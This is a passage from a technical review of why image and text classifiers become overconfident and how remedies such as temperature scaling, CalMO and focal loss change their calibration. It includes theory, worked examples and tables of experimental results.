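Mukhoti and colleagues tried stopping training earlier, by choosing the epoch with the lowest ECE on validation data. Test ECE improved, but test error was significantly higher.

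Scaling the logits leaves every predicted class unchanged, so the late gains in accuracy must come from other changes to the weights at the same time, not from overconfidence. Temperature scaling keeps those gains and undoes the scaling after training. Dividing all the logits of the 110-layer ResNet by one number removed most of its calibration error on CIFAR-100, which is probably the strongest evidence that the scale of the logits was the main problem in that network.

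Restraining the logits during training can also reduce overconfidence. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) added the average squared logit of the wrong classes to cross-entropy, which holds those logits near zero. The true-class logit can still grow, but confidence tends to approach 1 more slowly. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, this lowered ECE from 17.9% to 10.9% and slightly raised accuracy. On ImageNet, ECE fell from 6.7% to 6.3% for a ResNet but rose from 5.6% to 6.8% for an EfficientNet.

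### The calibration generalisation gap

The account so far depends on a difference between the training data, which the network fits perfectly, and the test data, which it doesn't. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, turned this into a way of analysing calibration error:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The last term is the calibration generalisation gap. The inequality is always true, so it says nothing about networks by itself. Carrell and colleagues combined it with two claims based on experiments with cross-entropy:

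1. Training ECE stays close to zero throughout training, even while the network still makes many mistakes on its training data.
2. The calibration generalisation gap is no larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error.

Together, the claims imply that test ECE is at most about as large as the gap between test and training error. A network with 12% test error and 10% training error should have an ECE of no more than about 2%. With the same test error and no training error, its ECE could be as high as 12%.

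The two-class example suggests why this might be so. With equal margins, the training loss is lowest when confidence equals training accuracy, whether that is 90% or 100%. If the network is just as confident on test data, its confidence exceeds its test accuracy by exactly the generalisation gap in accuracy. If it is somewhat less confident on test data, the excess is smaller.

For their main experiments, Carrell and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a collection of about five million synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10, and had the networks tell cars from trucks. They trained a small vision transformer for 100 epochs on only 10,000 images, few enough for it to fit them all, and followed it batch by batch:

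- **Batch 608:** Test error was still above 20%, but the network was well calibrated.
- **Batch 992:** Test error was lower, but the network was starting to become overconfident. Most of its predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or more.
- **Batch 4,032:** Training error and training ECE were approaching zero. Most predictions fell in the highest confidence bin, and test ECE was close to test error.

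The theory predicts that networks end up with confidence close to 1 on nearly every image and ECE close to the error rate. Of the networks from 2017, the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 had gone most of the way to this limit.

A second transformer received new images in every epoch, so it could not fit a fixed training set. Its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. But among transformers trained repeatedly on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, final test ECE rose almost linearly with test error. The second claim held throughout training for every type of network tested, including ResNets, MLP-Mixers and older convolutional designs. Experiments with all ten classes gave similar results.

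If the claims hold more widely, they would explain why network size, weight decay and the amount of training data can all affect calibration, since each can change the ordinary generalisation gap. But Carrell and colleagues state both claims informally and say that neither is universal. They also trained without data augmentation, which most image classifiers use. A small gap does not guarantee high accuracy, because a network that is wrong on 40% of both training and test images has no gap. Growing logits can only raise confidence, so they cannot explain why ConvNeXt and other recent image models are underconfident.

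### Margins, curvature and the choice of optimiser

The choice of optimiser also affects how large the margins become and whether they carry over to new data. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers, and tracked ECE alongside the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss bends as the weights change). On training data, ECE and curvature rose together, peaked at about the same time and fell together, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92 depending on the optimiser. So training ECE was not equally low at every stage, which qualifies the first claim of Carrell and colleagues.

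Margins connect the two quantities. Once every training example is correctly classified, each bin has an accuracy of 1, and ECE is simply 1 minus the average confidence. With K classes, the shortfall on an example with margin m lies between e^(−m)/K and (K − 1) · e^(−m). If Q is the average of e^(−m) over the training examples, then

Q / K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1) · Q

Curvature has an upper bound proportional to the same Q, provided the logits don't respond too strongly to small changes in the weights. Q shrinks as the training margins grow, so ECE and curvature have to shrink too.

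On test data, only the upper bounds still hold, and a few confident mistakes make them too loose to be useful. In the two-class example with margins of size 6, each wrong answer has a margin of −6 and contributes e^6, or about 403, to the average. If 5% of the answers are wrong, Q is about 20. The theorem guarantees only that ECE is below about 20, which is uninformative because ECE can never exceed 1.

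The experiments showed the same difference between training and test data. For plain gradient descent and two related methods, ECE and curvature were still closely correlated on test data (0.96 to 0.98). The correlation was 0.15 for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and −0.10 for Muon, a recent optimiser that rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally. Networks trained with Muon had a training ECE close to zero but remained badly overconfident on test data. Morosini and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large margins Muon produces on training examples.

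A large margin on a training image is of little use for similar test images if it disappears when the image changes slightly. Morosini and colleagues therefore designed a training objective, CalMO, that aims for margins that survive small changes:

loss = cross-entropy + λᵣ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) + λₛ · ‖∇ₓ m‖²

Here x′ is the image x with small changes chosen to raise the loss. The first added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the two images, and the second penalizes margins that change quickly with the input. Neither term compares confidence with accuracy.

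CalMO was tested on a 20-layer ResNet and CIFAR-10 with four optimisers, including SGD and SAM. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches, and SAM is a variant that lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights.

| Optimiser | Training ECE, cross-entropy | Test ECE, cross-entropy | Test ECE, CalMO | Test accuracy, cross-entropy | Test accuracy, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
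| SGD | 0.0% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| AdamW | 0.0% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| Muon | 0.3% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| SAM | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

CalMO helped Muon most, and Muon was the only optimiser that clearly needed both added terms. With SGD and AdamW, one of the terms alone gave an ECE at least as low as the full objective did. With SAM, CalMO's improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Focal loss gave a lower ECE than CalMO with SGD, at 2.9%, but raised ECE to 8.9% with SAM, so the best loss depended on the optimiser.

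In the table, Muon's test ECE with ordinary cross-entropy was between those of AdamW and SGD, so the evidence that Muon is unusually overconfident comes mainly from the small fully connected network. SAM had the highest training ECE of the four optimizers and by far the lowest test ECE.

These tests were small, with three runs per setting and only 10,000 training steps per run. All the accuracies were well below the 93.8% that Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet reached on the same data. Morosini and colleagues note that extra regularisation tends to help in such short runs, so the accuracy gains may not carry over to stronger networks. They also did not compare CalMO with temperature scaling, which might remove much of the same error with far less computation.

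## Can overconfidence arise without memorising the training data?

Growing logits explain overconfidence in networks that fit every training label, but simple classifiers that cannot memorise their training data can be overconfident too. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for logistic regression, even when the model is correctly specified and training examples far outnumber parameters.

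### Logistic regression with plenty of data

Logistic regression computes a logit for an input x as the weighted sum wᵀx, then turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Bai and colleagues studied it under ideal conditions. Each input has d features drawn from a standard normal distribution. Labels are drawn at random with probabilities given by σ(w*ᵀx), where w* is the true weight vector, so the model has the right form. Training finds the vector ŵ that minimises cross-entropy on n examples, without weight decay.

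They let d and n grow together at a fixed ratio. If d/n is small enough, the classifier is overconfident at every confidence p between 0.5 and 1, and

p − P(correct | confidence = p) ≈ C · d/n

The positive constant C depends on p and on the length of w*. For a confidence of 0.9 and a true vector of length 1, the formulas give a C of about 1.3. Predictions made with 0.9 confidence are therefore right about 88.7% of the time with 100 examples per parameter, and about 89.9% with 1,000. More data shrinks the gap, but the predictions remain overconfident.

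An excess of 1.3 percentage points is small compared with the 16.5% ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and the formula doesn't cover networks with more parameters than examples. So the theorem shows that overconfidence can arise without memorisation, but not how much of a deep network's overconfidence arises this way.

The result seems to hold beyond its assumptions. In simulations with 100 features and between 4 and 100 examples per parameter, logistic regression was overconfident at every ratio, and more so with fewer examples. Bai and colleagues also trained a multiclass version on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each with 3,072 pixel values, from five classes. It was overconfident on the real labels. They then drew new labels from the fitted classifier's own probabilities, so that the model was exactly right for the data, and a classifier trained on these labels was even more overconfident.

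### How estimation error causes overconfidence

With limited data, ŵ differs from w* in length and direction. Let θ be the angle between them. Among inputs with the same fitted logit z, the true logit follows a normal distribution with

mean = z · cos θ · ‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖

standard deviation = ‖w*‖ · sin θ

If ŵ is too long, the fitted logits are too large. If it points in the wrong direction, part of each fitted logit comes from chance patterns in the training sample that don't help predict new labels, so the true logit is closer to zero on average than the fitted one. The true logits also vary around their mean, which lowers the average probability when that mean is positive. The sigmoid flattens as a positive logit grows, so a true logit below the mean lowers the probability by more than one equally far above raises it.

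With 100 examples per parameter and a true weight vector of length 1, the fitted weight vector ŵ is about 3% too long and 12 degrees off in direction. A prediction of 0.9 has a fitted logit of 2.20, but the true logits of such inputs average 2.08, which corresponds to a probability of 0.889. Because these true logits vary, the average true probability is slightly lower, at 0.887.

Weight decay usually reduces this overconfidence, according to Bai and colleagues, as long as it shortens ŵ without turning it much further from w*. They add that the best amount of weight decay for calibration may differ from the best amount for accuracy, as Guo and colleagues found for a deep ResNet.

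A correction after training can remove the error completely in this setting. In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur (2025) derived the best function to apply to the fitted logits. This function averages the true probability over the normal distribution above and requires only the angle θ, which they showed how to estimate from data. They also studied Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the logits on held-out data. As the held-out set grows, Platt scaling converges to the same best function if the true probabilities follow a probit curve, which is very close to a sigmoid. If that curve is centred on a logit of zero, the intercept is zero and temperature scaling is enough. In the example above, the temperature would be about 1.07.

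### An activation function that reverses the result

Bai and colleagues then replaced the sigmoid with other increasing functions, both in the true probabilities and in the model, and changed the loss to match. Wherever the function's slope decreases as a positive logit grows, the classifier is overconfident if there is enough data. The slope of any function that levels off at 1 must decrease somewhere, so no such function makes the classifier underconfident at every confidence level.

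Underconfidence is possible where the curve steepens, because the spread in true logits then raises the average probability. Their example is

σ(z) = 1/2 + (z − sin z) / (4π) for z between −2π and 2π

with a value of 0 below that range and 1 above it. This curve is flat at z = 0 and steepens until z = π, where it reaches 0.75. The effect of the spread has to outweigh the errors in length and direction, however, and in simulations it did so only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. The example proves that overconfidence is not universal, but it is far too weak to explain underconfident image models such as ConvNeXt.

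### When does training on a proper loss give calibration?

A model of the wrong form can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one input feature and two equally common classes. In one class the feature is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and in the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally likely, and outside that range the class is certain.

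Logistic regression cannot represent these jumps. The slope that minimises cross-entropy is about 1.45, which gives the following result:

| Feature value | Share of inputs | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | 50% | 0.50 to 0.81 | 50% |
| Below −1 or above 1 | 50% | 0.81 to 0.99 | 100% |

The classifier is overconfident on half of its inputs and underconfident on the other half, with a calibration error of about 0.12. Replacing every confidence below 0.81 with 0.5 and every higher one with 1 would eliminate this error and lower the cross-entropy.

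As the split into calibration error and refinement implies, some adjustment of the predictions lowers a strictly proper loss unless the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues extended this to classifiers that are only approximately calibrated, and to smooth adjustments, meaning those that change no faster than the prediction itself. Let the gap be the largest reduction in squared loss that any smooth adjustment achieves. Then, for two classes,

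(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error is the largest average value of w(f(x)) · (y − f(x)), where y − f(x) is the prediction's error and w can be any smooth function with values between −1 and 1. If no smooth adjustment to the predicted probabilities lowers the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. If the smooth calibration error is 0.1, some smooth adjustment lowers the loss by at least 0.01. A similar result holds for cross-entropy when the adjustments are made to the logits instead of the probabilities.

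The condition can hold even when the loss is far above its lowest possible value. A classifier can miss many patterns in its inputs and still be calibrated if no simple adjustment to its outputs would lower the loss. Deep networks may reach this state because a few extra layers can compute any smooth adjustment, so further training or a slightly deeper network could find one that helps. Logistic regression has no such layers, and its logit must be a weighted sum of the features.

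The condition concerns the loss on new data, but training minimises the loss on the training set. Neither the overconfident 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 nor the underconfident ConvNeXt met the condition, since temperature scaling helped both so much.

Błasiok and colleagues suggest that newer networks are often better calibrated because they train on so much data that training loss and test loss are nearly the same. The vision transformer that Carrell and colleagues trained on new images in every epoch fits this explanation. But Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of the number of pretraining images on ECE, although their models were then trained further on a smaller dataset. Błasiok and colleagues call the link to real networks heuristic, since they have no proof that ordinary training reaches the condition.

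### One noisy label per example

Many inputs have no certain label. Suppose people label one kind of blurry photograph as a fox 80% of the time and as a cat 20% of the time. If the training set had many labels for each photograph, cross-entropy would be lowest at a probability of 0.8 for fox. With only one label per photograph, it is lowest at a probability of 1 for whichever label that photograph happened to get.

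A network that fits all these single labels has a confidence of 1 on every photograph. If a new person labelled the same photographs, the network would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Its ECE would be 0.32, the same as its error rate. A network that always answered "fox" with a confidence of 0.8 would be right 80% of the time and perfectly calibrated, so memorising the labels makes both accuracy and calibration worse here.

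Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, proved the general version. They assumed that the training set contains every possible input exactly once, with one randomly drawn label. If the network fits these labels perfectly, its confidence is 1 everywhere and its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy. This is an extreme case, because test images are normally new to the network and its confidence on them can be lower.

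Knowing how labelling errors arise doesn't stop accuracy from falling during training. Feng and colleagues tested forward correction, which adjusts the predicted probabilities for the known chance of each labelling mistake before computing the loss. With unlimited data, it would give perfect calibration. But even with the exact error probabilities, accuracy on CIFAR images peaked early and then fell to the level of a network trained without correction. Accuracy did, however, improve steadily as the number of noisy labels per image rose from one to ten.

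### Majority votes and human disagreement

Dataset builders often collect several labels per example and keep only the most common one, which can cause overconfidence without any memorisation. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed logistic regression when every labeller draws labels from the same true probabilities. A classifier trained on all the labels recovers the true weights as the number of examples grows. One trained on majority votes finds the right direction, but its weight vector is too long by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of labellers, and more examples don't correct this.

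A majority vote is more predictable than one person's answer. If each of 11 people independently chooses "fox" with probability 0.7, the majority chooses "fox" with probability 0.92. A classifier trained on majority votes learns to give "fox" a probability of roughly 0.92. That is too high for one person's answer, but not necessarily for the majority's, so whether the classifier is overconfident depends on what its probabilities are meant to predict.

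In the theory, using all the labels also gives better accuracy if the model describes the labellers correctly. If it doesn't, majority votes can give the more accurate classifier. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, models trained on majority votes were less accurate and worse calibrated than those trained on all the labels.

CIFAR-10H measures how much people disagree about ordinary photographs, using about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Dogah used these labels to repeat the temperature comparison from the sentence pairs. For three ResNets, the temperature fitted to the full spread of human labels was 1.26 to 1.32 times the temperature fitted to single labels, a much smaller ratio than for the sentence pairs. Using the higher temperature improved the Brier score against the human labels by 0.002 to 0.003 on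 the photographs, compared with 0.045 to 0.134 on the sentence pairs.

Some improvement was expected because Dogah fitted the higher temperature to the same kind of labels used for the evaluation. The ratios are also hard to interpret because Dogah chose the single-label temperature to minimise NLL and the higher one to minimise the Brier score. Still, the difference between photographs and sentences is large. Hidden disagreement probably explains little of the overconfidence on CIFAR-10, but it can explain a major part of it for ambiguous texts.

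### High confidence far from the training data

Some networks are also highly confident on inputs that belong to none of their classes. ECE on ordinary test data doesn't measure this overconfidence, which has a different cause. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains it for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

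A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. There, the differences between the logits grow in proportion to the input, so the softmax gives one class a probability approaching 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every starting input, unless two classes have exactly the same linear function in such a region. Temperature scaling only delays it, because dividing the logits by a fixed number doesn't stop their growth.

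Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But the networks that Hein and colleagues tested were also confident on images unlike their training data. The researchers tried two remedies, both of which add noise images to the training set and penalize high confidence on them. The second also searches for small changes to each noise image that make the network most confident. The table shows the results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

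| Training | Test error | Confidence on test images | Confidence on CIFAR-100 images | Confidence on house numbers | Confidence on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.87% | 0.949 | 0.764 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| With noise images | 8.87% | 0.946 | 0.761 | 0.327 | 0.100 |
| With altered noise images | 8.44% | 0.948 | 0.764 | 0.263 | 0.100 |

Both remedies lowered confidence on plain noise to 0.100, the minimum possible with ten classes. They did not lower it on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training data. On the CIFAR-10 test images, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 3.8 points with ordinary training and still by 3.5 and 3.2 points with the two remedies.

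## How does focal loss reduce confidence?

Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a network for becoming more confident on examples it already classifies correctly. Focal loss removes most of that reward. It multiplies each example's cross-entropy by a weight that shrinks as p, the probability of the true class, rises:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

The user sets γ to zero or a positive number before training. At γ = 0 the weight is always 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 3 an example with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.73, and one with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.001.

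*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced focal loss for object detectors that check a vast number of places in each image, nearly all of which contain only background. Each background place is easy to classify and adds little to the training loss, but together they can outweigh the few places that contain objects. With focal loss, a simple detector called RetinaNet was more accurate than all earlier detectors. Focal loss was designed to improve accuracy, and Mukhoti and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for overconfidence in 2020.

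### Faster learning on hard examples, slower learning on easy ones

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so the weight alone doesn't show how training changes. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p. Differentiating focal loss gives −1/p multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p

Both losses depend on the network only through p, so for any single example, g is the ratio of the focal gradient to the cross-entropy gradient for every parameter in the network. Raising p lowers the focal loss through both the logarithm and the weight. The second term in g comes from the change in the weight, and it is positive because log p is negative. Although the weight cannot exceed 1, this extra term means that g can.

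| Probability of the true class | g at γ = 1 | g at γ = 3 | g at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.094 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0038 | 0.00006 |

Compared with cross-entropy, focal loss speeds up learning while p, the predicted probability of the correct class, is below a threshold and slows it down above that threshold. The threshold is about 0.37 for γ = 1, 0.25 for γ = 3 and 0.2 for γ = 5. The slowdown is much larger than the speedup. At γ = 3, the gradient is at most about 29% larger than with cross-entropy, but at p = 0.9 it is 260 times smaller.

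This makes the margins grow more slowly, but they don't stop growing. With two classes and a large margin m, the slope of the focal loss is about (γ + 1) · e^(−(γ+1)m), compared with e^(−m) for cross-entropy. By the same reasoning as before, the margins then grow roughly as log t / (γ + 1) instead of log t. At γ = 3, training ten times as long adds about 0.6 to the margins instead of 2.3. But when each example has a single label, the focal loss is still lowest at p = 1, so a network that can fit every label would approach full confidence with enough training.

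Mukhoti and colleagues compared the last-layer gradients of a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with focal loss and with cross-entropy. The gradients were similar at epoch 10, but smaller with focal loss at epochs 100 and 200. They also trained a classifier with only two parameters on artificial data in which a tenth of the labels were deliberately flipped. Focal loss with γ = 1 gave the same boundary between the classes as cross-entropy, but smaller weights and much lower confidence on misclassified points. Cross-entropy almost always gave these points a confidence above 90%. With a tenth of the labels flipped, though, about 90% is the right confidence for most points, so the example doesn't show that focal loss's lower confidence is better calibrated.

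### The entropy bound

Mukhoti and colleagues also explain focal loss through the entropy H of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. For γ of at least 1,

focal loss ≥ cross-entropy − γ · H

The proof uses Bernoulli's inequality, (1 − p)^γ ≥ 1 − γp, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Multiplying both sides by −log p shows that the focal loss is an upper bound on cross-entropy minus γ times the entropy of the predictions. Minimizing the focal loss therefore lowers an upper bound on an objective that rewards spread-out predictions.

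The bound shows the direction of the effect but is a poor estimate of its size. With two classes, γ = 3 and p = 0.9, the focal loss is 0.0001 and the bound's right-hand side is −0.87. The right-hand side is lowest at p = 0.63, while the focal loss is lowest at p = 1. The gradient factor g describes training more exactly.

Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, start from the same bound and argue that focal loss reduces the curvature of the loss. Near the best-fitting parameters, each example's curvature term is multiplied by (1 − p)^γ, so a larger γ makes the term smaller. They conjecture that lower curvature leads to better calibration. The optimiser experiments by Morosini and colleagues are evidence against a general link, since curvature tracked test ECE closely for some optimisers but hardly at all for AdamW and Muon.

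### Choosing γ and the FLSD-53 schedule

In the 2020 experiments, increasing γ from 1 to 3 usually lowered ECE. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE was 12.9% at γ = 1, 8.6% at γ = 2 and 5.1% at γ = 3. Much larger values can make training fail. At γ = 7, the gradient at p = 0.5 is below 5% of its cross-entropy value, so learning nearly stops while the network is still uncertain.

Mukhoti and colleagues therefore let γ depend on the example. They wanted larger updates than cross-entropy gives when p is below about 0.25, and smaller ones otherwise. They derived a formula for the γ that puts this threshold at any chosen p. At each step, the resulting schedule, FLSD-53, uses γ = 5 if the example's current p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise.

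The FLSD-53 schedule differs from a constant γ = 3 only on examples the network gets badly wrong, and the difference is small. At p = 0.1, the gradient factor is 1.35 instead of 1.29. The two gave similar results, as expected from such a small difference. FLSD-53 had a lower ECE than the constant for the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 (4.5% against 5.1%) but a higher one for a wide ResNet (3.0% against 2.1%).

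### Focal loss is not strictly proper

Identical inputs can belong to different classes, each with a fixed true probability. A strictly proper loss is lowest, on average, only when the model predicts those probabilities. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero.

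With two classes, γ = 3 and an input that has a 0.956 probability of belonging to class A, predicting 0.956 for A gives an expected focal loss of 0.120. Predicting 0.70 gives 0.027, the lowest possible. The lower prediction raises the loss only from almost zero to 0.01 when the input belongs to A, but reduces it from 2.73 to 0.41 when the input belongs to the other class. The table shows the size of this effect for other predictions.

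| Prediction that minimises the focal loss | True probability, γ = 1 | True probability, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.956 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.994 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

At γ = 3, a network that perfectly minimised the expected focal loss would assign 90% confidence only to predictions that had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

The prediction that minimizes focal loss still keeps the classes in the right order. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that, for every γ, the class with the highest true probability gets the highest output. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, focal loss therefore leads to the highest attainable accuracy, even though the predicted probabilities are wrong.

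With two classes, the prediction that minimizes expected focal loss is underconfident unless the classes are equally likely or one is certain. With more classes, it is underconfident whenever its highest output is between 0.5 and 1. It can be overconfident when there are many classes and all the outputs are low, a case the entropy bound does not reveal. For example, with 1,000 classes and γ = 3, if the top class has a true probability of 0.041 and the rest are equally likely, the loss is minimized by an output of 0.05 for the top class.

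Since the error follows a known rule, a formula can undo it. If q is the output that minimises the focal loss, the true probability of class k is

c(q)ₖ = h(qₖ) / Σⱼ h(qⱼ), where h(v) = v / g(v, γ)

The correction has no parameters to fit and never changes the predicted class. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested it on an artificial three-class problem with known probabilities. Small networks trained with focal loss were underconfident, as the theory predicts. Temperature scaling brought their outputs closer to the true probabilities but left a large gap, whereas the correction reduced the calibration error almost to zero.

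### Two errors that can cancel

On CIFAR-10, the same formula made a 110-layer ResNet worse calibrated. The network had become overconfident by fitting single labels instead of learning the probabilities that minimise the expected loss. The underconfidence from focal loss had partly offset this overconfidence, and the formula removed only the underconfidence.

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, built an explanation of focal loss on this idea. They proved that focal loss splits into two parts, the map c from the formula above and a strictly proper loss applied to its result:

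focal loss of q = proper loss of c(q)

Training with focal loss is thus the same as adding c to the network as a fixed last layer, training with a proper loss, and removing the layer before using the network. The proper loss pushes c(q) towards calibration on the training data. Apart from the many-class exception above, c raises confidence, so removing it leaves outputs q that are underconfident on the training data. This underconfidence can offset the overconfidence that networks tend to show on test data.

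The map also resembles temperature scaling, which allows a rough estimate of its size. With two classes, c is nearly the same as dividing the logits by a temperature T with

1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85

With three classes, the fit is 1/T ≈ 0.64γ + 0.91, but it is less exact, and at large γ the probabilities are off by up to 8 percentage points. For common values of γ, c acts like a temperature of about 0.4 to 0.5. Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on new data. The product of the two temperatures is about 1, so a network trained with focal loss should need almost no correction, which is what Mukhoti and colleagues found for most of their image networks.

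The estimate assumes that predictions on test data need the same correction under both losses, which Komisarenko and Kull do not prove. The offset also requires the network to be less than fully confident on its training examples, because c leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. This condition holds in practice because the margins grow slowly.

### The 2020 comparison of losses

Mukhoti and colleagues compared focal loss with four alternatives on images and text. Besides cross-entropy, these were the Brier score used as a training loss, label smoothing with 5% of the target probability moved to other classes, and cross-entropy with a penalty based on the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). The results for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 were:

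| Loss | ECE | Best temperature | ECE after temperature scaling | NLL after temperature scaling | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.5% | 2.1 | 3.4% | 1.07 | 23.3% |
| Brier score | 6.5% | 1.1 | 3.6% | 1.00 | 23.4% |
| Cross-entropy with MMCE penalty | 15.3% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 1.02 | 23.2% |
| Label smoothing | 7.8% | 1.1 | 4.0% | 1.20 | 23.4% |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 5.1% | 1.1 | 2.0% | 0.87 | 22.8% |
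| Focal loss, FLSD-53 | 4.5% | 1.1 | 2.0% | 0.88 | 23.2% |

FLSD-53 cut ECE by 13 percentage points compared with cross-entropy, but after temperature scaling the difference was only 1.4 points. Test errors were almost equal. FLSD-53's lower NLL after scaling suggests that focal loss did more than change the overall level of confidence. However, the temperatures were chosen to minimize ECE on validation data, not NLL, so the NLL column is an imperfect measure of refinement.

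The pattern was similar on the other datasets. DenseNet is a network in which each layer receives the outputs of the layers before it, and Tree-LSTM is a network that processes a sentence according to its grammatical structure. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and SST contains film reviews that are either positive or negative.

| Data | Network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, FLSD-53 | ECE after scaling, cross-entropy | ECE after scaling, FLSD-53 | Error, cross-entropy | Error, FLSD-53 |
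|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 50 layers | 17.5% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 19.1% | 8.6% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 15.3% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 21.0% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 24.5% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 50 layers | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
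| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.4% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 4.5% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet, 50 layers | 15.3% | 1.8% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Convolutional text network | 17.9% | 6.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 26.7% | 28.0% |
| SST | Tree-LSTM | 7.4% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 12.9% | 12.8% |

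Averaged over the 11 rows, FLSD-53 lowered ECE by 7.8 points before temperature scaling and by 1.0 point after it. On CIFAR-10 the differences after scaling were at most 0.4 points, which may be noise on a test set of 10,000 images. FLSD-53 lowered test error for all the CIFAR-100 networks and raised it for all the CIFAR-10 networks, though by only 0.03 points for the 50-layer ResNet.

Focal loss did less well on text than on images. On 20 Newsgroups, error rose over cross-entropy by 1.3 points with FLSD-53 and by 2.6 points with a constant γ of 3, while label smoothing gave a lower ECE (4.8%) and a lower error (26.0%) than either. On SST, FLSD-53 raised ECE before temperature scaling. After scaling, FLSD-53 had the lower ECE on both text datasets, but cross-entropy had the better NLL (0.88 against 0.94 on 20 Newsgroups, and 0.41 against 0.50 on SST). On the nine image networks, FLSD-53 had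 the better NLL.

Focal loss also worked better than stopping cross-entropy training early. For the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, early stopping gave cross-entropy an ECE of 1.7% but a test error of 7.3%. FLSD-53, trained to the end, had an ECE of 1.6% and an error of 5.0%.

Focal loss also leaves more high-confidence predictions that a user can act on after temperature scaling. Before scaling, the 110-layer ResNet trained with cross-entropy gave 97% of CIFAR-10 test images a confidence above 99%, but it was right on only 96.3% of those. With focal loss, the share was 61%, and 99.5% of those predictions were right. Temperature scaling reduced the share to 11.5% for cross-entropy but only to 31% for focal loss, because the temperature was 2.8 for cross-entropy and 1.1 for focal loss.

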